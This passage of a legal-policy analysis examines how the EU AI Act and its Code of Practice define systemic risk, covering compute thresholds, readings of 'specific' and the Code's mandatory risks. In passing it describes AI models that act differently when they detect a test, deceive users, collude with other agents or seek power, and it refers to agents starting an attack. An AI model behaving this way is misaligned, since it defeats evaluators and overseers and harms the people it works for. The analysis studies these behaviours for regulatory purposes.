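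Because the criteria include the number of users, a model could in principle enter the class because it is popular. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure reach for this purpose. It concentrates on risks such as bias, which become relevant once many people use a model. This focus is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), under which a risk's market impact can come from a model's reach, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a very popular model with unremarkable capabilities, the provider might have few risks to assess that met the definition.

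Article 51 raises a similar problem at the top of the range. On a plain reading, it puts any model with high-impact capabilities in the class. Hacker and colleagues argue that such capabilities can't be enough, because one of the most advanced models might have near-perfect safeguards. In their view, a model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Article 52 gives them some support, since it lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk, which would make little sense if capabilities alone settled the question. But under recital 111, a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". The guidelines also call for evidence about capabilities, so a provider that relied only on its safeguards would probably struggle.

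### The threshold in late 2026

Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. It can do so through a delegated act, which it drafts itself and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

In February 2025, before the rules applied, *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials were already looking for other criteria. Later that year, according to the regulatory news service MLex, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

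In February 2026, LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a new threshold, and that tens of models were likely to pass the existing one within months.

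The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the threshold or replaced its guidelines by late November 2026. The *Article 51* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 10²⁵. The Commission has been more active on enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. The newsletter also covers an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computation. Moving the threshold to 10²⁶ would not help with that, because the authorities would still mostly have to rely on the company's own count.

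### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to understand the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

On the first reading, a risk is systemic only if its whole category is new. Help with cyberattacks would not qualify, because older models can already provide at least a little. They can also produce disinformation and some information relevant to weapons, so this reading would exclude most of the risks that led lawmakers to write the rules.

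On the second reading, a risk is specific to new models if it is significantly higher in them than in old ones. For example, both an old model and a new one might help someone who wants to make a chemical weapon, but the old one might provide little more than a textbook does, while the new one corrects the person's mistakes at every step. A risk that is roughly equal in old and new models doesn't count, even if it is very high.

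Under the third and broadest reading, the risk only has to come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too. Producing text is such a capability, so any sufficiently large harm from generated text could count, including discrimination and false information.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the third reading but conclude that the second prevails. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and large amounts of computation, which would make little sense if writing text were enough. They also note that the Commission's guidelines describe high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models. The copy of the guidelines published by PPC Land (2025) goes slightly further than the Act and describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models themselves. In favour of comparing levels, Hacker and colleagues cite the Act's definition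 of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and the statement in recital 110 that systemic risks increase with capabilities, since both imply that risk is a matter of degree.

This is a persuasive reading of a difficult text, but recital 110 also names bias and false content as examples of systemic risk without requiring advanced models to be worse in these respects. On the second reading, these examples would count only if advanced models turned out to be worse.

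The second reading also needs a baseline, which the Act doesn't provide. If each new generation of models raises some risk by 20 percent, a provider that compares its model with the previous generation may decide that the increase isn't significant, while one that goes back five generations finds that the risk has grown by a factor of about 2.5 (1.2⁵). If every provider used the previous generation as its baseline, the risk could keep growing without ever counting as systemic.

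### False information as a test

Language models sometimes invent facts, a fault usually called hallucination. It is a good test of the three readings because older models also hallucinate, often more than newer ones.

Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues, who asked chatbots for references to medical research. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 40 percent, against 29 percent for its newer GPT-4. Both models are now very old, and one task isn't enough to tell how often current models invent things. But other studies that Hacker and colleagues cite also found that the rate falls as models get larger and newer.

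False information is not a systemic risk on the first reading, because it is an old category of risk. It can be one on the third reading, because the most advanced models also produce text and can spread falsehoods through thousands of products.

The second reading requires more work because severity matters as well as the number of errors. If we count only errors, the newer model is safer and the risk isn't systemic. But people may believe a false statement more readily when the writing is better and the source looks genuine. Suppose readers act on 10 percent of the older model's false answers and 20 percent of the newer model's. Out of 100 answers, the older model then misleads readers 4 times (40 × 0.10) and the newer one 5.8 times (29 × 0.20). The two models mislead readers equally often when readers are about 1.4 times as likely to act on the newer model's errors (40 ÷ 29). Chelli and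 colleagues' rates don't measure how often readers act on errors, so a provider would need an experiment in which some people read the older model's errors and others read the newer one's.

Hacker and colleagues see this as a narrow basis, at best, for treating hallucinations as a systemic risk. They are more confident about discrimination. Research on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. Developers can train models to express less open prejudice, but some studies find that subtler associations become stronger as models grow. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies, partly because people use and trust the most advanced models more widely.

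Wider use supports this conclusion only weakly under the second reading, because popularity makes the harm larger but isn't a capability. Greater trust is a better argument if people trust the model because it performs so well, since the harm would then at least be connected to what the model can do.

### Ambiguity and the Union market

Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises another criticism of the definition, from a 2025 paper by its research fellow Theodoros Karathanasis. He considers the wording of Article 3(65) ambiguous and partly redundant. He objects to its use of both "high-impact" capabilities and a "significant impact" on the market. The first phrase concerns where the risk comes from and the second how far it extends, but readers can easily confuse them. He worries that providers will exploit the ambiguity, for instance by accepting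 that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic.

The wording is also close to circular. A model is presumed to pose systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities, systemic risks are those specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models. The Act does not state in any of these steps how dangerous a capability must be. The list of protected interests, such as public health and fundamental rights, gives the definition some content, but the only indication of how much harm is enough is the word "significant".

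Hacker and colleagues object more strongly to the market condition. If the Union market means only trade and money, it is an odd measure of discrimination, damage to democratic debate or harm to the environment. They suspect that the condition comes from the Act's roots in product-safety law and from its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. But the EU's law on large online platforms has the same legal basis and no such condition.

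They propose reading "market" more broadly. The Union market operates under laws that protect fundamental rights, so an attack on those rights is also an attack on the market's foundations. Article 3(65) supports this reading because it allows a market impact to arise from negative effects on fundamental rights. They admit that this isn't conclusive, since the provider or the Commission must still find an impact on the market as well as the effect on rights.

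The market condition may matter less in practice than in theory, because any harm large enough to worry a regulator would probably also cost money. Biased recruitment puts people in the wrong jobs, as Hacker and colleagues note, and biased lending deprives some people of credit. An epidemic would disrupt trade. The difficult cases are harms with little visible economic effect, such as a slow loss of trust in courts or elections, and a provider could use the condition to avoid assessing them. Hacker and colleagues want the Commission to issue guidance that adopts the broad reading for now, and lawmakers to delete the condition later.

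### A moving frontier and a fixed line

New models overtake the most advanced ones every few months. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" because a model can lose its high-impact capabilities without changing, when a competitor releases something better. They add that if progress slowed and a dozen models performed about equally well, nobody could say which were the most advanced.

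The computation threshold has the opposite fault, because it is fixed. Llama 3 405B was close to the frontier when Meta published it in 2024, but in 2026 its capabilities fall far short of those of the most advanced models. It still falls under the presumption because it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer cover the model, even though people who had already downloaded it could still use it as before.

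That may be less alarming than it sounds, because an old model adds little to what a criminal can already do if much better models are available. But this depends on the criminal being able to use the better models, whose providers may refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Nobody can do the same for a model that is already on the criminal's own computer.

Efficient training poses another problem for the threshold. Digital Magazin objects that a well-designed model below the threshold might develop more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful one just above it. The developer of the invented model with 600 billion parameters, for example, could train it for twice as long and still use less than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. The threshold excludes that computation because it covers only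 computation done before deployment.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the Act's reliance on "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" more generally. The Act originally defined AI systems without favouring any technology and judged them in context, whereas a count of operations suits only one way of building AI. Hacker and colleagues add that such a count can miss a small system embedded in critical infrastructure and catch a very large model that few people use.

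Most of these critics want to change the Act's threshold, but they disagree on how. Companies that want lighter duties favour a higher number. Anyone who worries about efficient models would want a lower one, or a capability test instead.

### The case for a fixed line

The best argument for counting operations is that a company can do it before the model exists. Testing for dangerous capabilities has to wait until there is a model to test, and by then an accident may already have happened. The count is also fairly hard to dispute. A provider and the Commission should reach nearly the same total if they have the same records, but they could honestly reach different benchmark scores, because those depend on the prompts, tools and time the model gets.

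The exceptions in Article 52 and Annex XIII deal with some of the mistakes that a crude threshold will make. They seem better suited to models above the threshold, where the provider has notified the AI Office and has a strong incentive to explain why its model is harmless. A provider below the threshold benefits from staying silent, so the Commission largely depends on its own monitoring and on alerts from the scientific panel. Erben and colleagues suggest improving the threshold itself through regular reviews, with advice from expert groups, which would at least keep it from becoming outdated for years between political debates.

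Hacker and colleagues accept that the EU may limit these duties to certain providers. A threshold can spare small companies an excessive burden, make the law predictable and help inspectors focus on the most likely sources of trouble. It could be based on computation, benchmark results, release date or company size. They object that the Act presents this choice about who has duties as if it were a fact about which models are dangerous. The EU could exempt some providers without claiming that their models pose no systemic risk, but the Act defines systemic risk as a risk that only the most capable models can pose.

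Examples of harm from less advanced models include image models that produce fake nude pictures of real people and old banking systems that fail repeatedly. The Omnibus ban on such image systems shows that EU law can deal with a harm without calling it systemic.

The word "specific" in Article 3(65) also limits which risks companies above the 10²⁵ threshold have to look for, because Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks as the Act defines them. A better threshold wouldn't remove this limit. If a risk counts as "specific" to the most advanced models only when older models don't pose it, the provider of the world's most advanced model might decide that it need not assess biased loan decisions as a systemic risk, because a model from 2023 was just as biased. If lawmakers removed "specific" from the definition and kept 10²⁵ as the test for who has duties, the same companies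 would have duties, but they could no longer exclude a risk because an older model also posed it.

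## Types, nature and sources of risk in the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but gives no method for finding them. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets one out. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter as independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the Code.

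Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that signatories who follow the Code comply with the Act. However, the chapter itself states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By late July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI had voiced support, while Meta had announced it would not sign.

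Appendix 1 of the chapter describes risks by their type (what they harm), nature (how they behave) and sources (what gives rise to them). These headings come from Article 56 of the Act, which, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), calls for the Code to identify the type and nature of systemic risks, including their sources.

### Five types of harm

The five types are harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, the same protected interests listed in Article 3(65). Samwald and colleagues add examples that signatories have to draw on. Some would be familiar to any safety engineer, such as major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure. Others are easier to overlook, including harm to public mental health, concentration of power and harm to "non-human welfare", which presumably means mainly animal welfare.

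The types overlap, as the appendix acknowledges. If a popular chatbot gave teenagers dangerous advice about dieting, the harm would fall under public health, safety and arguably children's rights. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, sorted its examples into groups, with privacy under fundamental rights and false content under society as a whole. The final version no longer assigns examples to types, which is less tidy but avoids arguments over where to put false claims about vaccines, which could harm both public health and public debate. A provider uses the types to make a long first list of possible risks, so it matters little if one risk appears twice.

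To shorten its list of risks, a provider has to look at the nature of each one, because almost every serious harm falls under at least one of the five types.

### Essential and contributing characteristics

Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk, taken from Article 3(65): the link to high-impact capabilities, the significant impact on the Union market, and the spread across the value chain. In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs call the link to capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

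The Code's wording about spread differs slightly from the Act's. On its most natural reading, Article 3(65) of the Act requires that the risk can spread, whereas Appendix 1.2 of the Code requires that the impact can. The difference matters for weapons because the ability to help a weapon-maker can pass from product to product, but the deaths from one attack can't. The Code still treats chemical and biological weapons as a systemic risk, so its drafters evidently didn't intend the condition to exclude them.

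The appendix then lists six contributing characteristics:

- Capability-dependent: the risk grows with the model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier. Help with designing a virus is an example, because a model that understands more biology can solve more of the problems.
- Reach-dependent: the risk grows with the model's reach, as with a chatbot that slightly distorts news about an election.
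- High velocity: the harm may happen faster than anyone can respond.
- Compounding or cascading: the risk can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- Difficult or impossible to reverse: repair would take extraordinary effort, money or time, as after the publication of a dangerous model's parameters.
- Asymmetric impact: a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The appendix doesn't weight these characteristics or set a minimum number. The natural reading is that a systemic risk needs all three essential characteristics, while the contributing ones give a provider more reason for concern. A risk with five contributing characteristics might be outside the definition if it lacks an essential one, and a slow, reversible risk with only one contributing characteristic might be inside it if it has all three essential ones.

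A "capability-dependent" risk is not necessarily "specific to high-impact capabilities". For example, old models already write passable fraudulent emails, and each new generation writes better ones, so the risk grows with capabilities. Whether it is specific to the most advanced models depends on how much worse the newest models make it, and on which of Hacker and colleagues' three readings of "specific" the provider adopts. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty rather than resolving it, and makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. The Code gives providers more questions to ask about a risk, but it repeats the Act's term without choosing among the three readings, so this uncertainty remains.

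### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The Code defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with others. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 of them in three groups, and providers may add more.

A few of the 14 model capabilities are obviously dangerous, such as offensive cyber capabilities and the ability to help someone acquire weapons. Most are useful skills that can also make harm worse, such as planning over long periods, using software tools and learning new tasks. "Self-reasoning" includes a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. This ability need not harm anyone directly, but a model that detects a test might behave better during the test than afterwards, which would make the provider's results misleading.

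The final version adds one capability that was not in the March 2025 draft, the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The entry is odd because it names a result rather than a skill. An engineer can check whether a model finds weaknesses in software, but to test for this entry, the engineer would first have to work out which skills could lead to such an infringement.

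The 10 propensities concern what a model tends to do. Suppose two models are equally able to deceive users, but one does so in 1 conversation out of 10,000 and the other in 1 out of 100. If each has 5 million conversations a day, the first deceives users in 500 of them and the second in 50,000, even though both would get the same score on a capability test. A report from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, argues that assessing systemic risk requires more than capability tests, and proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks.

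Other propensities in the list are discriminatory bias, misalignment with what people intend, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The last two propensities are "colluding" with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them. For example, two shopping agents would be colluding if they kept prices high without anyone telling them to, and two delivery robots would fail to coordinate if each waited for the other to move. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that these entries, and the capability of learning new tasks, closely match the problems that AI agents raise.

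The remaining 13 entries are affordances and other factors. An affordance is something a model's setting lets it do. The same model is much less dangerous in a closed chat window than with a command line and access to a factory's control system. This group also includes how the provider releases the model, how many people use it, how easily someone could remove its safeguards and whether a thief could copy it.

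Some of these factors are outside the provider's control. The "offence-defence balance" depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well their targets can protect themselves. A model that finds weaknesses in hospital software is more dangerous if hospitals take six months to install security updates than if they take six days. The provider can't make hospitals install updates faster, but it can release the model later or give defenders access first.

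The sources of risk make a legal category easier to test. *Harmful manipulation* is too broad for a single experiment, but an engineer can measure how often a model deceives people in a given setting. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) measures existing tests against the three groups. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) instead assigns 19 public benchmarks to particular harms, then assigns those harms to the Code's four mandatory risks. It needs the intermediate step because benchmarks measure specific behaviours, while the legal categories are broad.

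### The procedure in Measure 2.1

Measure 2.1 turns the appendix into a procedure:

1. The provider lists risks that could come from its model and could be systemic, starting from the five types.
2. It analyses relevant characteristics of each risk, such as its nature and sources.
3. On the basis of this analysis, it decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four specified systemic risks, whatever the analysis found. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

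To make the first list, the provider has to consider research and incident records, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and information from the EU's AI Office and scientific panel. Incidents include near misses as well as accidents. According to a recital, providers should also extrapolate current rates of adoption and the course of research. A company with 500 business customers that expects 5,000 next year should therefore consider how a fault would affect 5,000 customers.

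Under the March 2025 draft, signatories would have started with the mandatory risks and then selected others only if these were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The final version starts with an open list, which makes it harder for a provider to stop after the four mandatory risks. But the provider still decides which of the other risks are systemic, and one that wanted a short list could reject each risk as not specific enough. In cases of doubt, the Code requires signatories to interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

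### An attack on a power grid and the failure of a shared model

Two invented cases illustrate the procedure. In one, a criminal group uses a model to break into the control systems of a regional power grid and cuts off electricity for two days. In the other, 3,000 services across the EU depend on one model, including pharmacy prescription checks, bank fraud checks and a benefits office. The provider installs a faulty update, and all 3,000 stop working properly.

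Both risks belong on the first list. The attack threatens safety, public security and, once hospitals lose power, public health. The shared failure threatens public health and society as a whole, and the examples in Appendix 1.1 include risks to critical sectors. The second step is to compare each risk with the characteristics in Appendix 1.2.

| Characteristic | Attack on the grid | Failure of the shared model |
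|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Yes, if new models help far more than old ones | Doubtful |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Yes | Yes |
| Can spread across the value chain | Yes, since many products may pass on the ability | Yes, all 3,000 services fail |
| Capability-dependent | Yes | Partly, since firms trust better models with more important work |
| Reach-dependent | Partly, since one group of attackers is enough | Yes |
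| High velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Compounding or cascading | Yes, water pumps and phones need electricity | Yes, patients without medicines go to hospital |
| Difficult to reverse | Yes, if the attackers destroy equipment | Mostly no, the provider can restore the old version |
| Asymmetric impact | Yes | Yes, one update is enough |

The provider can test the first row for the attack. It could ask 40 teams with some technical training to break into a copy of the grid's network, giving 20 an older model and 20 the new one. Suppose 1 team succeeds with the older model and 9 with the new one. If the models were equally helpful, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time. The provider would then have good evidence that the new model poses a significantly higher risk, as Hacker and colleagues' second reading requires.

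A cyberattack on a power grid combines several sources of risk. The model needs offensive cyber capabilities and probably the ability to plan and use tools. The attackers may also need to remove its safeguards or steal a copy, and the outcome depends on how well the grid is defended. The model's propensities matter less if people direct every step, but would matter far more if the model started the attack itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An attack of that kind could fall under two of the Code's specified risks, cyber offence and loss of control.

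The third step is easy because the attack has all the essential characteristics and is therefore systemic. In the fourth step, the provider would have had to add it anyway, because the definition of cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The analysis still helps the provider decide what to examine. If the danger depends on removing safeguards, for instance, testing only the public version would miss it. The Code's definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.

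The shared failure has very different sources, including a lack of reliability, the number of business users and the vulnerability of places such as pharmacies that have no backup. None of these is a capability, which makes the decision in the third step difficult. An outdated model with the same 3,000 customers could have failed in the same way.

A provider could argue that firms rely on its model only because it is so capable. To check this, the provider would have to find out which services could run on an older model. If 2,400 of the 3,000 could, the same faulty update to an older model would have stopped all 2,400, so the newer capabilities make the failure only a quarter larger. If only 600 could, the newer capabilities make it five times as large. On the second reading of "specific", the shared failure would probably not qualify in the first case and might well qualify in the second.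 But counting services is a crude measure, because the few that need the best model could be the most important.

If the provider decides that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, it can leave out the shared failure. The fourth step won't add it back, because nobody has attacked or manipulated anyone, and a provider that can restore the old version within hours hasn't lost control of its model.

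This is a strange result for a law that took its term from finance. The shared failure hits thousands of firms at once and spreads to others, much like Kaufman and Scott's common shock. But the Code treats cascading as only a contributing characteristic, which can't make up for a missing essential one. Under the earlier *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories were to consider "single points of failures" that arise when a whole system relies on a few models. This example is missing from the March 2025 draft and from Appendix 1 of the final version.

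*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a test that would suit this case better. It counts dependence on a few model providers as a systemic risk if, among other conditions, the dependence could impair all or part of a sector and the risk comes from general-purpose AI rather than from market structure in general. The shared failure clearly meets the first condition and probably meets the second, since the fault is in the model. Neither condition requires the model to be among the most advanced.

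As in the hiring and lending example, only the provider is in a position to see how large the failure would be. This holds even if others should fix the problem. A defender of the Code could reasonably argue that pharmacies and banks should arrange their own backups, and that tests of dangerous capabilities wouldn't prevent a faulty update.

### Changes since the first draft

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) already had sections on the types, nature and sources of risk. Its "types" were specific risks, such as cyber offence and loss of control, rather than the broad interests the word now refers to. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 19* notes that these risks went beyond those in the Act and seemed to draw on international sources such as the G7's code of conduct.

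The section on nature changed most. It originally had eight dimensions, and a provider would describe a risk by choosing a value for each.

| Dimension in November 2024 | Closest equivalent in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Origin: the model's capabilities or its distribution | Capability-dependent and reach-dependent |
| Actor: a state, group, individual, AI agent or nobody | None, but the sources include the number and motivation of malicious actors |
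| Intent: intentional or unintentional | None, but the sources include misalignment and inappropriate use |
| Novelty: with or without precedent | Specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Balance of probability and severity | None, but the Act's definition of risk guides interpretation |
| Velocity: gradual, sudden or changing | High velocity |
| Visibility: open or hidden | None |
| Course of events: linear, recursive, compound or cascading | Compounding or cascading |
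| No equivalent | Difficult to reverse, and asymmetric impact |

The original dimensions helped providers describe a risk but not decide whether it was systemic. Knowing that a risk is unintentional, gradual and hidden helps a provider understand it, but gives no more reason to put it on the final list. The drafters were aware of this gap and asked readers which criteria should define a systemic risk. The next draft listed high velocity, cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetric impact, each of which gives a provider reason for concern. The March 2025 draft combined these in a single list with two others, specificity to advanced capabilities and significant impact. The final version separated the essential characteristics from the contributing ones, so a provider can see which characteristics come from the Act.

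The change also made slow and hidden harms less prominent. For example, millions of pupils might let one chatbot correct their essays and, over ten years, begin to write and argue alike. The original draft named the "homogenisation" of knowledge as a concern, and a provider could have described this harm as gradual, covert and unintentional. In the current list, it is reach-dependent and may be difficult to reverse, but it isn't fast, doesn't set off a chain reaction and doesn't come from a few people or events. The Code sets no minimum number of characteristics, so the provider could still treat the harm as systemic, but could easily overlook it next to a power cut that has nearly all of them. Hidden influence now appears mainly in the description of harmful manipulation, which covers deliberate persuasion better than unplanned side effects.

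Dropping actor and intent matters less, since a provider that works through the sources of risk has to consider both attackers and misaligned models. Dropping the recursive course of events, in which a harm feeds back on itself, is a clearer loss. The original draft also listed feedback loops in the use of data and models as a source of risk. For example, if a model writes much of the text on the internet and the provider trains the next model on that text, an error can grow with each generation. The final Code includes neither entry, although "interactions with other AI models" might cover some of these cases.

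The drafters made smaller changes to the sources of risk. They stopped calling capabilities and propensities "dangerous" after the original version, and explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves. They also added lawlessness and failures of coordination. The list of capabilities grew from 6 entries to 14, but the count exaggerates the change because many of the original entries combined several abilities. For example, autonomy, scalability and learning new tasks shared one entry.

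### How independent the dimensions are

The type, nature and source of a risk often overlap, so a provider that knows one can learn something about the others. The Code lists offensive cyber capability as a source and cyber offence as a specified risk. It treats manipulation as a capability, a harmful way of using a capability, and another specified risk. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, but explains it almost entirely through sources such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

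Some items changed category between the November 2024 draft and the final version. The draft listed automated AI research and large-scale discrimination as systemic risks. In the final version, automated AI research is a capability that could contribute to loss of control, discriminatory bias is a propensity, and non-discrimination is one of the interests that a risk might harm. The ability to process images and sound moved from affordances to capabilities, while scalability moved from capabilities to affordances.

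Overlap is mostly harmless when a provider is looking for risks. A provider that starts with the harm, by asking how a grid might lose power, will think of cyber-attacks, and so will one that starts with the model's ability to break into computers. Each may also find risks that the other would miss, such as a blackout that an operator causes by trusting a wrong forecast.

The overlap is a bigger problem when the provider judges how serious a risk is. Suppose it records that a risk comes from a model's capabilities, is capability-dependent and is specific to high-impact capabilities. All three entries could rest on the same test result, so they may not be separate reasons for concern. The number of users can likewise count twice, as a source of risk and as a reason to call the risk reach-dependent. A provider could avoid this by noting the evidence next to each entry. In the grid example,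 the experiment with 40 teams would then appear beside several entries, and readers could see that it was one experiment.

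## The dispute over which risks the Code makes mandatory

The Code requires signatories to treat four specified risks as systemic, but lets them decide whether others, such as discrimination or the failure of a shared model, qualify. While experts were still drafting the mandatory list, human-rights groups and some of the Act's negotiators thought it left out too much. Staff at Hugging Face thought most of its entries were too speculative to be mandatory.

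### From six mandatory risks to four

The drafters published three versions before the final one. In the table, "mandatory" means every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic, and "must consider" means a signatory had to think about the risk but could then reject it.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
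| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Must consider |
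| Loss of privacy | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | Open question | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |

Some entries kept their names while their content changed. Cyber offence originally covered any risk from finding or exploiting weaknesses in software, but from December 2024 it covered only large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The CBRN entry grew in March 2025 to include accidents, and to cover models that make attacks more destructive as well as those that make them easier.

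The definition of manipulation changed the most. The original entry included disinformation and loss of trust in the media. Under the March 2025 version, manipulation had to cause people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The final definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. A campaign that convinces a million people that an election was stolen would fit it even if none of them acts on the belief.

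The discrimination entry in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* closely matched the hiring and lending example. It mentioned models that pass illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems, and it excluded deliberate misuse. Three months later, the drafters moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration".

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required signatories to define risk tiers, including a tier they would consider unacceptable, only for the mandatory risks. Because of the move, a provider would not have had to state in advance how much discrimination was too much, as it would have for help with a cyberattack.

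### The objection that the Act names fundamental rights

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, responded within a week with *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), which points out that Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights and that recital 110 mentions bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. It adds that, under the Act, the serious incidents providers must report include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and that the Commission can write its own rules if a technical standard neglects those rights. CDT thought it made little sense to reject a standard for neglecting fundamental rights but accept a code that does the same.

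Legislators from several parties who had negotiated the Act, including Parliament's lead negotiator, also complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. In a letter that became public on 25 March 2025, they wrote that lawmakers had never intended the assessment of these risks to be voluntary, and that a code couldn't narrow what lawmakers had agreed.

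They thought the drafters had confused the test for which models the rules cover with the test for which risks providers must assess. A model may be covered because of its capabilities, but they thought its provider must then assess every systemic risk to health, safety, rights or society, including risks that don't come from those capabilities.

Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, illustrate this with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek says that training R1 took less computation than the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk because it has many users. DeepSeek could then sign the Code and do nothing about biased or harmful answers, since older models give those too, even though R1's wide reach makes those risks worse.

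Calling the further risks in the March 2025 draft "optional" was slightly inaccurate, because a signatory still had to select any that passed the draft's test of foreseeability and specificity. But the drafters also described them as risks that providers "may choose" to assess, and a company that wanted to ignore discrimination could have quoted that wording in its defence.

The legal objection also needs qualification, because a voluntary code can't repeal Article 55. The drafters acknowledged in the same draft that providers must still assess systemic risks the Code leaves out. If large-scale discrimination meets the Act's definition, a provider must assess it even if the Code doesn't mention it. The critics' real worry was that nobody would enforce this duty.

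### Hugging Face's objection to the mandatory risks

Hugging Face speaks partly for small and open-source developers. Its commentary on the original six risks, *EU AI Act* (2024), objects that the list follows the safety policies of a few large companies. It says that three of the six entries depended mainly on malicious users and that loss of control had no clear definition. It also argues that automated AI research could contribute to a risk but isn't one itself. The drafters may have agreed, since they soon made automated AI research part of another entry.

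The commentary's main complaint is that the list missed the most likely harms, which come from companies and public bodies using immature AI in important settings. It suggests that errors in AI-written code could cause something like the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. It also describes several public services that each use a biased model, so that the same people lose out every time. Hugging Face proposed a category for inappropriate use of AI in critical settings, which would have covered the earlier example of 3,000 services that fail together.

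In response to the March 2025 draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepts cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers can measure, but proposes moving the other three mandatory risks to the optional list, at least until the next review in two years. It cites a study that found no immediate biological weapons risk from the models of the time. It also criticises the draft for letting developers decide for themselves what counts as "harmful" or as "manipulation".

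Hugging Face also considered the requirement unfair to small developers. A large company can always run some tests related to manipulation and publish the results, but a small one relies on methods that researchers have developed together and agreed on. Hugging Face argued that no such methods existed for these three risks. The drafters expected the rules to affect only 5 to 15 companies, but Hugging Face doubted this because small teams were catching up with large ones. The computation threshold would still exempt some of those teams.

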